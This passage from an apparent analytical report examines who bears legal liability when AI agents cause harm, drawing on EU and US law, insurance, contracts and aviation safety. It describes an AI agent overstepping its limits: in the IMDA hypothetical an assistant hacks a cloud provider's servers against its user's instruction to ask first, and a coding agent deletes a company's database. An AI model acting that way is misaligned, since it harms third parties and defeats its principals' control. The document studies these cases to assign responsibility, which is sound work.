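The test for developers is stricter in one respect, because "had reason to know" is close to negligence. Carelessness is rarely treated as a serious crime, but Murphy has said that the heads of AI companies could go to prison. A developer may find it hard to deny knowing that a modern coding model can hack, and the dispute would then be about which safeguards were reasonable.

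The bill was still only a proposal as of 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. Its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the administration prefers voluntary commitments that it calls "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a company could decide it no longer felt bound.

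### Directors and senior managers

When a company is liable, the people who run it usually don't have to pay personally. Directors have their own duties under company law, but they owe those duties to the company. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. The marketplace, or shareholders acting on its behalf, can sue directors who neglect the fraud agent, but seller 4412 can't sue them for breaching this duty.

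Such suits are hard to win in Delaware, where many large US companies are registered. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, shareholders have had to show that directors acted in bad faith, either by never trying to set up a system for reporting major risks or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after its contaminated products killed three people. The board had no procedure for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. The marketplace's directors would be in a similar position if they let an agent decide who may trade and never asked for a report on its mistakes. They would almost certainly not be liable if they received such reports and made an honest error in judging them.

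Executives can also be liable to outsiders for wrongs in which they personally took part, but holding the title of chief executive is not enough. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI on the basis of his alleged personal participation.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime goes further for financial firms. Parliament created it after the 2008 banking crisis, when regulators found it hard to connect failures with particular executives. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they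 had taken such steps, but dropped this before the regime started, so the regulator has to prove that they hadn't.

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without doing enough to check that assurance. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that an agent is safe could face the same criticism.

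The regime deals well with the problem of many hands, because it settles who answers for an area before anything goes wrong. It could also turn a senior manager who has the title but no budget into a moral crumple zone. The test of reasonable steps offers some protection, since nobody can reasonably be expected to take steps the firm won't pay for. The manager should at least have objected in writing, though. Regulators have fined very few people under the regime, so its effect probably comes more from managers' caution than from punishment. The regime doesn't apply to an ordinary online marketplace.

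### Should deployers be strictly liable?

Under strict liability, a deployer would pay for harm its agent caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with a limit of two million euros for death or injury. In 2022 the European Commission instead proposed a milder directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

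The main practical argument for strict liability is that a suspended seller can't see the evidence of the organisation's failures, such as not setting up alerts or not testing an update. Castleton lost to the Post Office partly because the Post Office held the records. Under strict liability, the seller would only have to show that the agent caused the loss.

The legal scholar Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that people do too much of a risky activity if they are liable only for negligence. Suppose that even with perfect care, the fraud agent wrongly suspends five honest sellers a day, costing them 500 euros in total. It saves the marketplace 400 euros a day compared with employing staff who don't make these mistakes, so it does more harm than good. A careful marketplace that is liable only for negligence will still use the agent, because the sellers bear the loss. If the marketplace has to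 pay the 500 euros, it will go back to using staff. If the agent saves 600 euros a day, the marketplace can keep it, compensate every seller and still save 100 euros.

If a clerk carelessly suspends an honest seller and the seller has a claim, the employer pays however well it supervised the clerk, whereas if an agent makes the same mistake, the employer may pay only if it supervised the agent poorly. A company could then reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with software, which gives it a reason to automate even if the software does the job no better.

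Opponents reply that the deployer often can't prevent the harm. PocketOS couldn't inspect the model behind its coding agent, and a small company might go bankrupt over a defect in someone else's product. The company could try to recover the money from its vendor or buy insurance, but insurers have little experience with agents and may charge a lot or refuse cover. Rinkerman (2026) also notes the objection that liability could slow American AI development in its race with other countries. That objection applies more to developers than to a marketplace that suspends sellers.

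A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as harm the agent caused. Every fraud detector, like every careful clerk, sometimes suspends honest people. If a clerk relied on forged documents that would have deceived anyone, the employer wouldn't have to pay for the decision, so it's hard to see why it should pay when an agent makes the same one. Full strict liability would treat the software more harshly than a person and could discourage companies from using an agent that makes fewer mistakes than their staff.

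A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The deployer would be liable whenever it would have been liable for the same act by an employee, unless it could prove that a careful employee could have made the same mistake. This puts the burden of proof on the side that holds the records, much as the Amsterdam court did with Uber, and removes the liability advantage of replacing clerks with software. But the rule requires a comparison with human work, which doesn't work for cases like Knight Capital's four million trades in 45 minutes. Full strict liability is easier to justify for agents that can do that much damage at a speed no person could match, because the deployer chose the speed and can insure against the damage or set a limit.

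## How liability is divided among developer, vendor and deployer

If the marketplace has to compensate its sellers, it will want to recover some of the money from the companies that built and sold the fraud agent. It may have a good case, since it could see very little of their testing.

### When each party could have prevented the harm

Several parties can be responsible for one harm, because it often takes more than one failure to cause it. At least three companies could have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database: PocketOS with a narrower access token, Cursor with an approval step, and Railway with a delay on deletions.

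A common principle is that whoever has the power to prevent a harm should be liable for it. The law professor Guido Calabresi made an economic case for this in 1970, arguing that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Liability gives a company a reason to reduce the risks it can control, whereas a company that can do nothing about a risk can only pay for it.

The principle alone doesn't settle how to divide liability, because each of the three companies could have prevented the whole loss of PocketOS's data and so could be held fully responsible. It helps to compare the burden of each precaution. A delay on deletions is easy for Railway to add and protects every customer, and limiting a token takes minutes. An approval step in Cursor would also have interrupted many harmless tasks. On that comparison, Railway and PocketOS should bear more of the loss than Cursor.

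Victims can often avoid disputes over how liability is divided, because under joint and several liability each responsible party owes them the full amount. The parties settle their shares among themselves afterwards. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the developer has to cover the vendor's share. Many US states have restricted this rule, and in those states the victim may lose the bankrupt vendor's share.

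### The agent that wanted to book a class

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 people from law, government and industry to study who should pay for harm caused by AI agents. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, who didn't speak for their companies. IMDA's discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), tests the law on a hypothetical case.

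Alice uses a personal assistant agent from a vendor, Company Y. She gives it access to a document with her contact and card details, stored by a cloud provider, Z. She always tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or drastic. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight Z is down for maintenance, so the agent can't read the document and hacks Z's servers to get it. The attack prolongs Z's downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and thieves use some of them to steal identities. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that it would normally have consulted Alice about such a drastic step, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

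| Party | What it controlled | What it did or could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and safety tests | Could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed known gaps |
| Tool provider | The software that clicks and types for the agent | Supplied a tool that worked properly, but might have blocked known harmful sites |
| Company Y | The agent's tools, permissions and approval features | Could have tested for illegal shortcuts and built in a human check |
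| Alice | Her instructions, and how closely she watched | Told the agent to ask first |
| Cloud provider Z | Its own security | Met the industry standard |

"Each controls a slice, none controls all of it," as a government technology executive puts it in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*

Most of the group thought that existing law could handle many cases involving agents, but a negligence claim in this case could fail at every step. Company Y may owe no duty to Z or the other victims, because a duty to them could amount to a duty to the whole world. Every party may have taken reasonable care. If one didn't, the victims would struggle to prove that its mistake caused the hack. The agent's written reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, but that reasoning can be wrong.

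The loss may also be too remote, since hacking a server goes far beyond booking a class. Some members answered that everyone in the chain knows agents behave unpredictably and accepts that risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view, citing published incidents. This argument is persuasive for an agent with a browser and wide permissions. But as IMDA's group pointed out, a court still needs a defined type of harm, and "something unexpected" is too vague.

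The group also considered strict liability, perhaps with one party compensating the victims first and then recovering from the others. Company Y would be the best candidate because it chose the agent's tools, could have put the approval step outside the agent's reach, and could spread the cost over all its subscribers. Alice could only give instructions, and the developer did not know that Z existed.

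Strict liability still rewards testing, because a company that pays for every accident saves money each time its testing prevents one. Some members' objection that it discourages testing by treating careful companies like careless ones is therefore weak. The group's concern about open-ended liability is more serious, since one leak can harm thousands of people. The group discussed capping the amount of liability or limiting it by distance from the agent. Under the strictest distance limit, Z could presumably claim, but the victims of identity theft could not, although they had even less to do with the agent than Z did.

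### Software as a product in EU law

From 9 December 2026, EU law will make software companies strictly liable for certain kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. An AI agent's vendor counts as its manufacturer. The model's developer can also be liable as the maker of a defective component, and an injured person may claim the full amount from either.

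A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, however careful the manufacturer was. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so Company Y couldn't avoid liability by stating in its terms that agents sometimes take unexpected actions. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

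Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for most AI agents means as long as anyone uses them.

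Products put on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a later modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Under the directive, the change must be substantial, for example because it creates a new hazard.

A developer's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This could matter for AI models, whose makers often can't predict a particular fault. But the test is what anyone could have known, so a developer that ignored published research can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states can also exclude the defence, and Finland plans to keep doing so.

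The directive places little liability on deployers. It covers a deployer that builds its own agent, puts its own name on one or substantially modifies one, but not a company that buys an agent and ignores its alerts. A deployer's neglect also doesn't reduce what the vendor owes an injured person. The vendor might have to pay in full for an injury that the deployer could easily have prevented, and then try to recover part of the money under national law. This departs from the idea that liability should fall on whoever has the power to prevent harm, but it spares the victim a dispute between two companies.

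### Who may claim, and for what

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of loss.

| Loss | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A warehouse robot injures a worker | Covered, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Covers the cost of restoring them, but there may be no loss if a free backup exists |
| A fault ruins a laptop used for both work and private life | Covers the laptop, but not files used for work |
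| An agent deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | Not covered |
| An agent withholds a seller's payout | Not covered, because the loss is purely economic |
| An agent leaks personal data or discriminates | Not covered by itself, though other laws may apply |

A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for instance by lacking legally required logging. If an AI system is too complex for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link, it can be enough to show that the defect or the link is likely. The company can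 rebut any of these presumptions.

### A late start in many countries

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws.

Germany published its new product liability act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from companies outside the case. If someone sues only the vendor, the court could order the model's developer to disclose its test results. However, the developer may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its failure to disclose doesn't create a presumption against the vendor.

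In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). France and Spain had reported no significant progress when Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) surveyed them this autumn. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law implements it, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules or sue the state for its delay.

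National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for presuming a defect in complex cases, which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that Britain's Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products and will take comments until 14 January 2027.

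The AI Liability Directive would have helped people with claims outside the product rules, including claims against deployers, but the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). A careless deployer's liability therefore still depends largely on each country's law.

### Vendors in American courts

American courts are settling similar questions case by case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its characters for months, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let her pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided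 whether the app was defective. Dickinson Wright cites the ruling as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI as a product, but a trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor whose software screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and was rejected. He alleges that it discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, which could make the company their legal agent. In May 2025 the judge let Mobley seek out other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If the theory succeeds, both an employer and a vendor that takes over its decisions will have a duty not to discriminate.

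California bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but the developer, vendor and deployer can still blame one another. The dispute therefore shifts from whether anyone is responsible to how they should share the loss. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case could help settle how much protection a developer owes the public.

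### How contracts move the risk

Companies usually agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. IMDA's group gives an example of how this can help. A company's purchasing agent buys goods all week, but staff review the orders only once a week, so the company can ask its suppliers for the right to cancel any purchase within seven days.

Contracts can also shift a risk to someone who can't control it. Dickinson Wright quotes a major AI provider's updated terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. If a developer imposes such a term on a vendor, and the vendor imposes one on the marketplace, the marketplace pays for faults in a model it can't inspect.

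An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, can move the cost back. For example, a vendor may promise to pay if injured outsiders sue its customer. Large AI companies commonly offer to cover copyright claims over what their models produce, but that doesn't help when an agent deletes a database. Even a broad indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it can't pay or the contract caps its liability at a year's fees.

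These contract terms don't bind people who didn't sign them. Z never agreed to Company Y's terms, so Y can't use them to make Z bear the cost of the hack. A disclaimer may still influence whether a court finds a duty of care. The EU directive forbids companies to limit their liability to injured people by contract, though they can still agree on how to divide the cost among themselves. Laws on unfair terms also limit some disclaimers between a company and its own customers.

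### Insurers step back, and a few step in

A company can pay an insurer to take the risk, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text or code, so the exclusion probably applies to agents built on language models. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, meant for directors' and professional liability policies. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay, but the insurer could dispute the claim.

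Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to offer cover for AI systems that perform worse than they did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with an audit of their safeguards. An insurer that inspects an agent first can charge a careless deployer more, which gives the deployer a reason to take more care.

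Insurers worry most about many customers making a claim at once. If one faulty model cost 1,000 marketplaces 108,000 euros each on the same Friday, the total would be 108 million euros.

### Dividing 108,000 euros

In the marketplace example, the fraud agent ran for 4.5 hours and withheld 108,000 euros from 270 honest sellers. The marketplace could end most of that harm by paying the money out. Suppose instead that the agent sent each seller's 400 euros to customers as refunds, and nobody can get it back. The marketplace still owes the sellers their money under its contracts, so it pays all 270 and then asks the vendor and the developer to contribute.

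Suppose first that the cause was a faulty model update. The developer released a new version although its own tests had shown that the model misread delivery records. The vendor installed the update without trying it on old cases. The marketplace reacted as quickly as a careful company could. The developer and the vendor should bear the whole loss. It seems reasonable for the developer to bear 60% and the vendor 40%, because the developer knew about the fault and the vendor only failed to look for it, but a court could easily choose different figures.

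Now suppose that the same update triggered an alert at the marketplace after half an hour. Staff could have decided within an hour to stop the agent and taken another half hour to do it, so the agent would have stopped after two hours, at a cost of 48,000 euros. Instead they ignored the alert for two and a half hours, which cost another 60,000 euros. The marketplace should bear that 60,000, because once the alert had arrived, it could have stopped the agent more easily than anyone else. The other two should split the 48,000 as before. The marketplace could object that there would have been no alert without the faulty update, and a court might make the developer share the later loss too.

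These shares assume that liability follows the power to prevent harm. The contracts may divide it very differently. Suppose that the vendor is liable to the marketplace for faults in the model, but only up to one year's fees (30,000 euros), and that the developer's terms make the vendor solely responsible.

| Who bears the loss | Faulty update, by power to prevent | Faulty update, under the contracts | Ignored alert, by power to prevent | Ignored alert, under the contracts |
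|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | €64,800 | €0 | €28,800 | €0 |
| Vendor | €43,200 | €30,000 | €19,200 | €30,000 |
| Marketplace | €0 | €78,000 | €60,000 | €78,000 |

Under the contracts, the marketplace pays 78,000 euros whether or not it ignored the alert. The developer pays nothing in either case, so it has little financial reason to hold back a faulty version.

The marketplace would struggle to get around the contracts by suing the developer directly. It has no contract with the developer, and the update injured nobody and damaged no property. In England and most of the United States, a negligence claim for purely economic loss would usually fail. German law is also restrictive, while French law is more open to such claims. The EU directive doesn't help, because it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover this kind of loss. The sellers would face most of the same obstacles if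 they sued the developer.

The marketplace therefore has to protect itself before it signs. It could ask for a higher limit on the vendor's liability for faulty updates and for the right to test each new version of the model before the agent uses it. A small customer may get neither, but it can still set its own limits on the agent. A cap of 20 suspensions an hour would have kept the loss to about 31,000 euros, and the vendor would have had to repay nearly all of it.

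## How aviation joins authority to responsibility

Under the marketplace's contracts, the developer could have prevented the loss but paid none of it. Aviation rules are meant to avoid this mismatch by giving each party the power to carry out its duties. Six parties share responsibility for an airline flight: the pilot in command, the dispatcher, the airline, a named executive, the manufacturer and the regulator.

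### Who answers for a flight

The pilot in command, usually the captain, has legal charge of the aircraft. The US regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR, 2026) makes this pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and gives them the final say on how to operate it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as necessary, but must explain this in writing if the regulator asks.

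The airline has operational control, meaning authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. It exercises much of this authority through a dispatcher, a licensed employee on the ground who plans flights and follows their progress. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the dispatcher and the pilot in command jointly responsible for planning and releasing a flight. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* (2026), they may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can keep the aircraft on the ground.

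After take-off, the dispatcher has to cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the pilot thinks it can't continue safely. If an emergency needs an immediate decision and the dispatcher can't reach the pilot, the dispatcher must declare the emergency and do whatever they consider necessary. The marketplace had no such rule for the evening when its only authorised director was on a plane.

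Dispatchers work for the airline, which loses money when a flight diverts. In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet with a jammed stabiliser crashed off California, killing 88 people. A dispatcher had earlier raised scheduling problems when the crew wanted to land in Los Angeles. Investigators recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, tell airlines not to suggest that crews continue a flight for the sake of the schedule, according to the FAA's *AC 120-101 CHG 1*. European rules don't require airlines to have a dispatcher who shares responsibility in this way.

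The manufacturer holds the type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of a design. The manufacturer must make sure the design meets safety standards and must report serious defects. The regulator can order a repair to every aircraft of that type or ban them all from flying.

| Role | Duty | Power that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command | Keep the aircraft and everyone aboard safe | Final say in flight, even against the rules in an emergency |
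| Dispatcher | Share responsibility for the release, then monitor the flight | Refuse the release or cancel the flight |
| Airline | Exercise operational control | Decide which flights start and who flies them |
| Accountable manager | Answer for the safety of the whole operation | Control its money and staff |
| Manufacturer | Design a safe aircraft and report defects | Change the design and its instructions |
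| Regulator | Oversee all the others | Withhold approval or ground a fleet |

Someone who delegates a task remains responsible for it. On US charter flights, the director of operations may let others decide whether to start or divert a flight, but stays responsible for those decisions.

### The executive who controls the money

Every airline must name one executive who is accountable for safety, called the accountable manager in Europe and the accountable executive in the United States. The eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025) requires this executive to have final authority over the company's operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. A safety director who has to ask the finance department for money to hire a mechanic therefore can't hold the post.

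The executive must also sign a safety policy that commits the company to providing the necessary resources. The company must specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk, so that a junior manager can't accept one on its behalf.

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because whoever controls the safety budget usually has to make a profit too. The rules allow this because an independent safety officer with no budget could only give advice. They partly offset the conflict by requiring other managers to report to the executive on safety and by letting the regulator inspect the company.

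### A button on each control wheel

A pilot can't be the final authority over an aircraft without being able to disengage its autopilot. The eCFR's *Flight guidance system* (2026), which covers large aircraft, requires a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on both control wheels, where each pilot can reach it while flying. It also requires a similar control for the automatic throttle on the thrust levers.

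Disengaging the autopilot must also be safe. Under normal conditions, it must cause no more than a slight disturbance to the flight path. If a pilot pushes against the controls while the autopilot is on, the autopilot must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage.

Pilots also need to know what the autopilot is doing. The cockpit must display the autopilot's current mode. The position of a switch doesn't count as a display, because the autopilot may have changed mode by itself. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a distinct light and sound.

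Designers of AI agents could easily overlook that last requirement. If the fraud agent stops without a warning, the marketplace's staff won't know they now have to look for fraudsters themselves.

### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were flying towards the same point at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues coordinated commands for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

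An air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, and the DHL crew's issued a command to descend. The DHL crew obeyed TCAS, but the Russian crew obeyed the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS commands and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

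Both crews would have survived if they had both followed TCAS, and probably also if the DHL crew had stayed level while the Russian crew obeyed the controller. International rules didn't clearly establish which order took priority. The Russian crew's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an extra. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after similarly conflicting orders, but the international rules had not been clarified by the time the DHL and Russian aircraft collided over Überlingen.

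In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS command immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless obeying it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the danger has passed. During that time, the controller is also no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from the others involved.

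TCAS should take precedence because it coordinates both aircraft, updates its information faster than a controller's radar did, and does only one well-tested job. An organisation needs to decide in advance which order prevails when software and people conflict, and it shouldn't always be the software's. If the marketplace's automatic cap blocks further suspensions while a manager is telling the fraud agent to clear a backlog, the cap should stay in force until someone has checked why the agent reached it.

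In 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. Unlike the controller, the managers had the power to end the practice of leaving one controller alone at night.

### Software that pilots hadn't heard of

Airlines began flying the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made the nose rise more readily at steep angles. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like the older ones so that pilots would need little extra training. It therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

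1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the angle was too steep while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This lasted up to about ten seconds.
3. A pilot could interrupt MCAS and tilt the stabiliser back with a switch on the control wheel.
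4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS checked the sensor again. If the reading was still too high, it pushed the nose down once more, and it could repeat this indefinitely.

A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down again and again in level flight. The first version had also needed a second signal, a high load on the aircraft, before it would activate. During development Boeing removed that condition so that MCAS would work at lower speeds, and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026) reports that Boeing did not tell key FAA staff about changes to the software before they decided how much training pilots needed. Pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS.

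The autopilot disengage button couldn't stop MCAS, which worked only when the autopilot was already off. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped other automatic movements of the stabiliser, didn't stop MCAS either. The pilots could cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches and then move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. Boeing assumed the pilots would recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and react within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

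### Two crashes in less than five months

On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia had trouble with the stabiliser. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped them work out that they should use the cutoff switches, and they landed safely. Their written report left out important details, including that they had used the switches.

Another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft the next morning. One sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

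Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. This crew used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots couldn't turn the hand wheel against the force of the air. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

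The crew had left the engines at take-off power, which made the wheel harder to turn. US and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to how the crew had handled the emergency. That criticism is fair, but the pilots also faced false speed readings and a continuous stall warning within a few minutes of take-off. The first crew could have stopped MCAS but lacked the information they needed. The second crew had that information, but their method of stopping MCAS failed at high speed.

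### How regulators grounded the fleet

The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) and at least 42 countries had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. The FAA followed on 13 March, three days after the second crash. In its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the agency relied on wreckage and satellite data that showed "some similarities" between the accidents. It had not proved, or claimed to have proved, that they had the same cause.

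The order also allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing, but not to take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a court to review the order. An airline that disobeyed it could lose its certificate.

The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective work on each aircraft, new pilot training and maintenance before that aircraft could fly again. The new software compares both sensors and activates only once each time they show a steep angle. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The two accidents cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each*.

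The power to ground aircraft saves lives only if someone uses it in time. The FAA had the same power after the first crash, and it had an estimate of how many more crashes might follow. By the standard that applies to the fraud agent, the threshold for grounding the aircraft should have been very low, because nobody could undo the harm from another crash.

### What the company paid, and what individuals paid

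In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company met certain conditions. The Citizen reports that Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion went to its airline customers and $500 million to the families of the dead.

Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. In return, Boeing agreed to provide another $444.5 million for the families, pay a $243.6 million fine, and spend $455 million to improve compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

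O'Connor thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 after concluding that he had no power to refuse. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes him calling the prosecutors' fear of losing at trial "unserious", because they had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, left the dismissal in place on 31 March and refused in May to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

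Most families settled their civil claims privately. In three cases over the Ethiopian crash, juries set the compensation for victims' families: $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million, including interest, in August. The Greek news site Newsbeast's *Η Boeing καταδικάστηκε να καταβάλει 29 εκατομμύρια δολάρια* reports that two suits over that crash then remained, and that the last Lion Air suit had been settled in February.

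Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a chief technical pilot at Boeing who had dealt with the FAA over training for the 737 MAX. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat whom Boeing's engineers had not told about the changes to MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, lost his job in December 2019. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a regulator's allegations that he had misled investors, without admitting them. Boeing's directors settled a shareholder suit in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against directors and officers over the safety problems that led to a panel blowing out of a 737 MAX in January 2024 (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

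So the company paid billions, but no court has convicted anyone. An acquittal may be the right result for a technical pilot whose colleagues kept him uninformed, but it leaves open who at Boeing should have made sure the FAA knew what the software did. By then, US rules required airlines, but not aircraft manufacturers, to name an accountable executive. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to extend its safety management rules to manufacturers. Under the eCFR text, those that held the relevant certificates in May 2024 have until 28 May 2027 to comply, which includes naming an accountable executive.

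### Aviation's roles in an agent deployment

The marketplace has counterparts for most of aviation's roles, but they often lack the powers.

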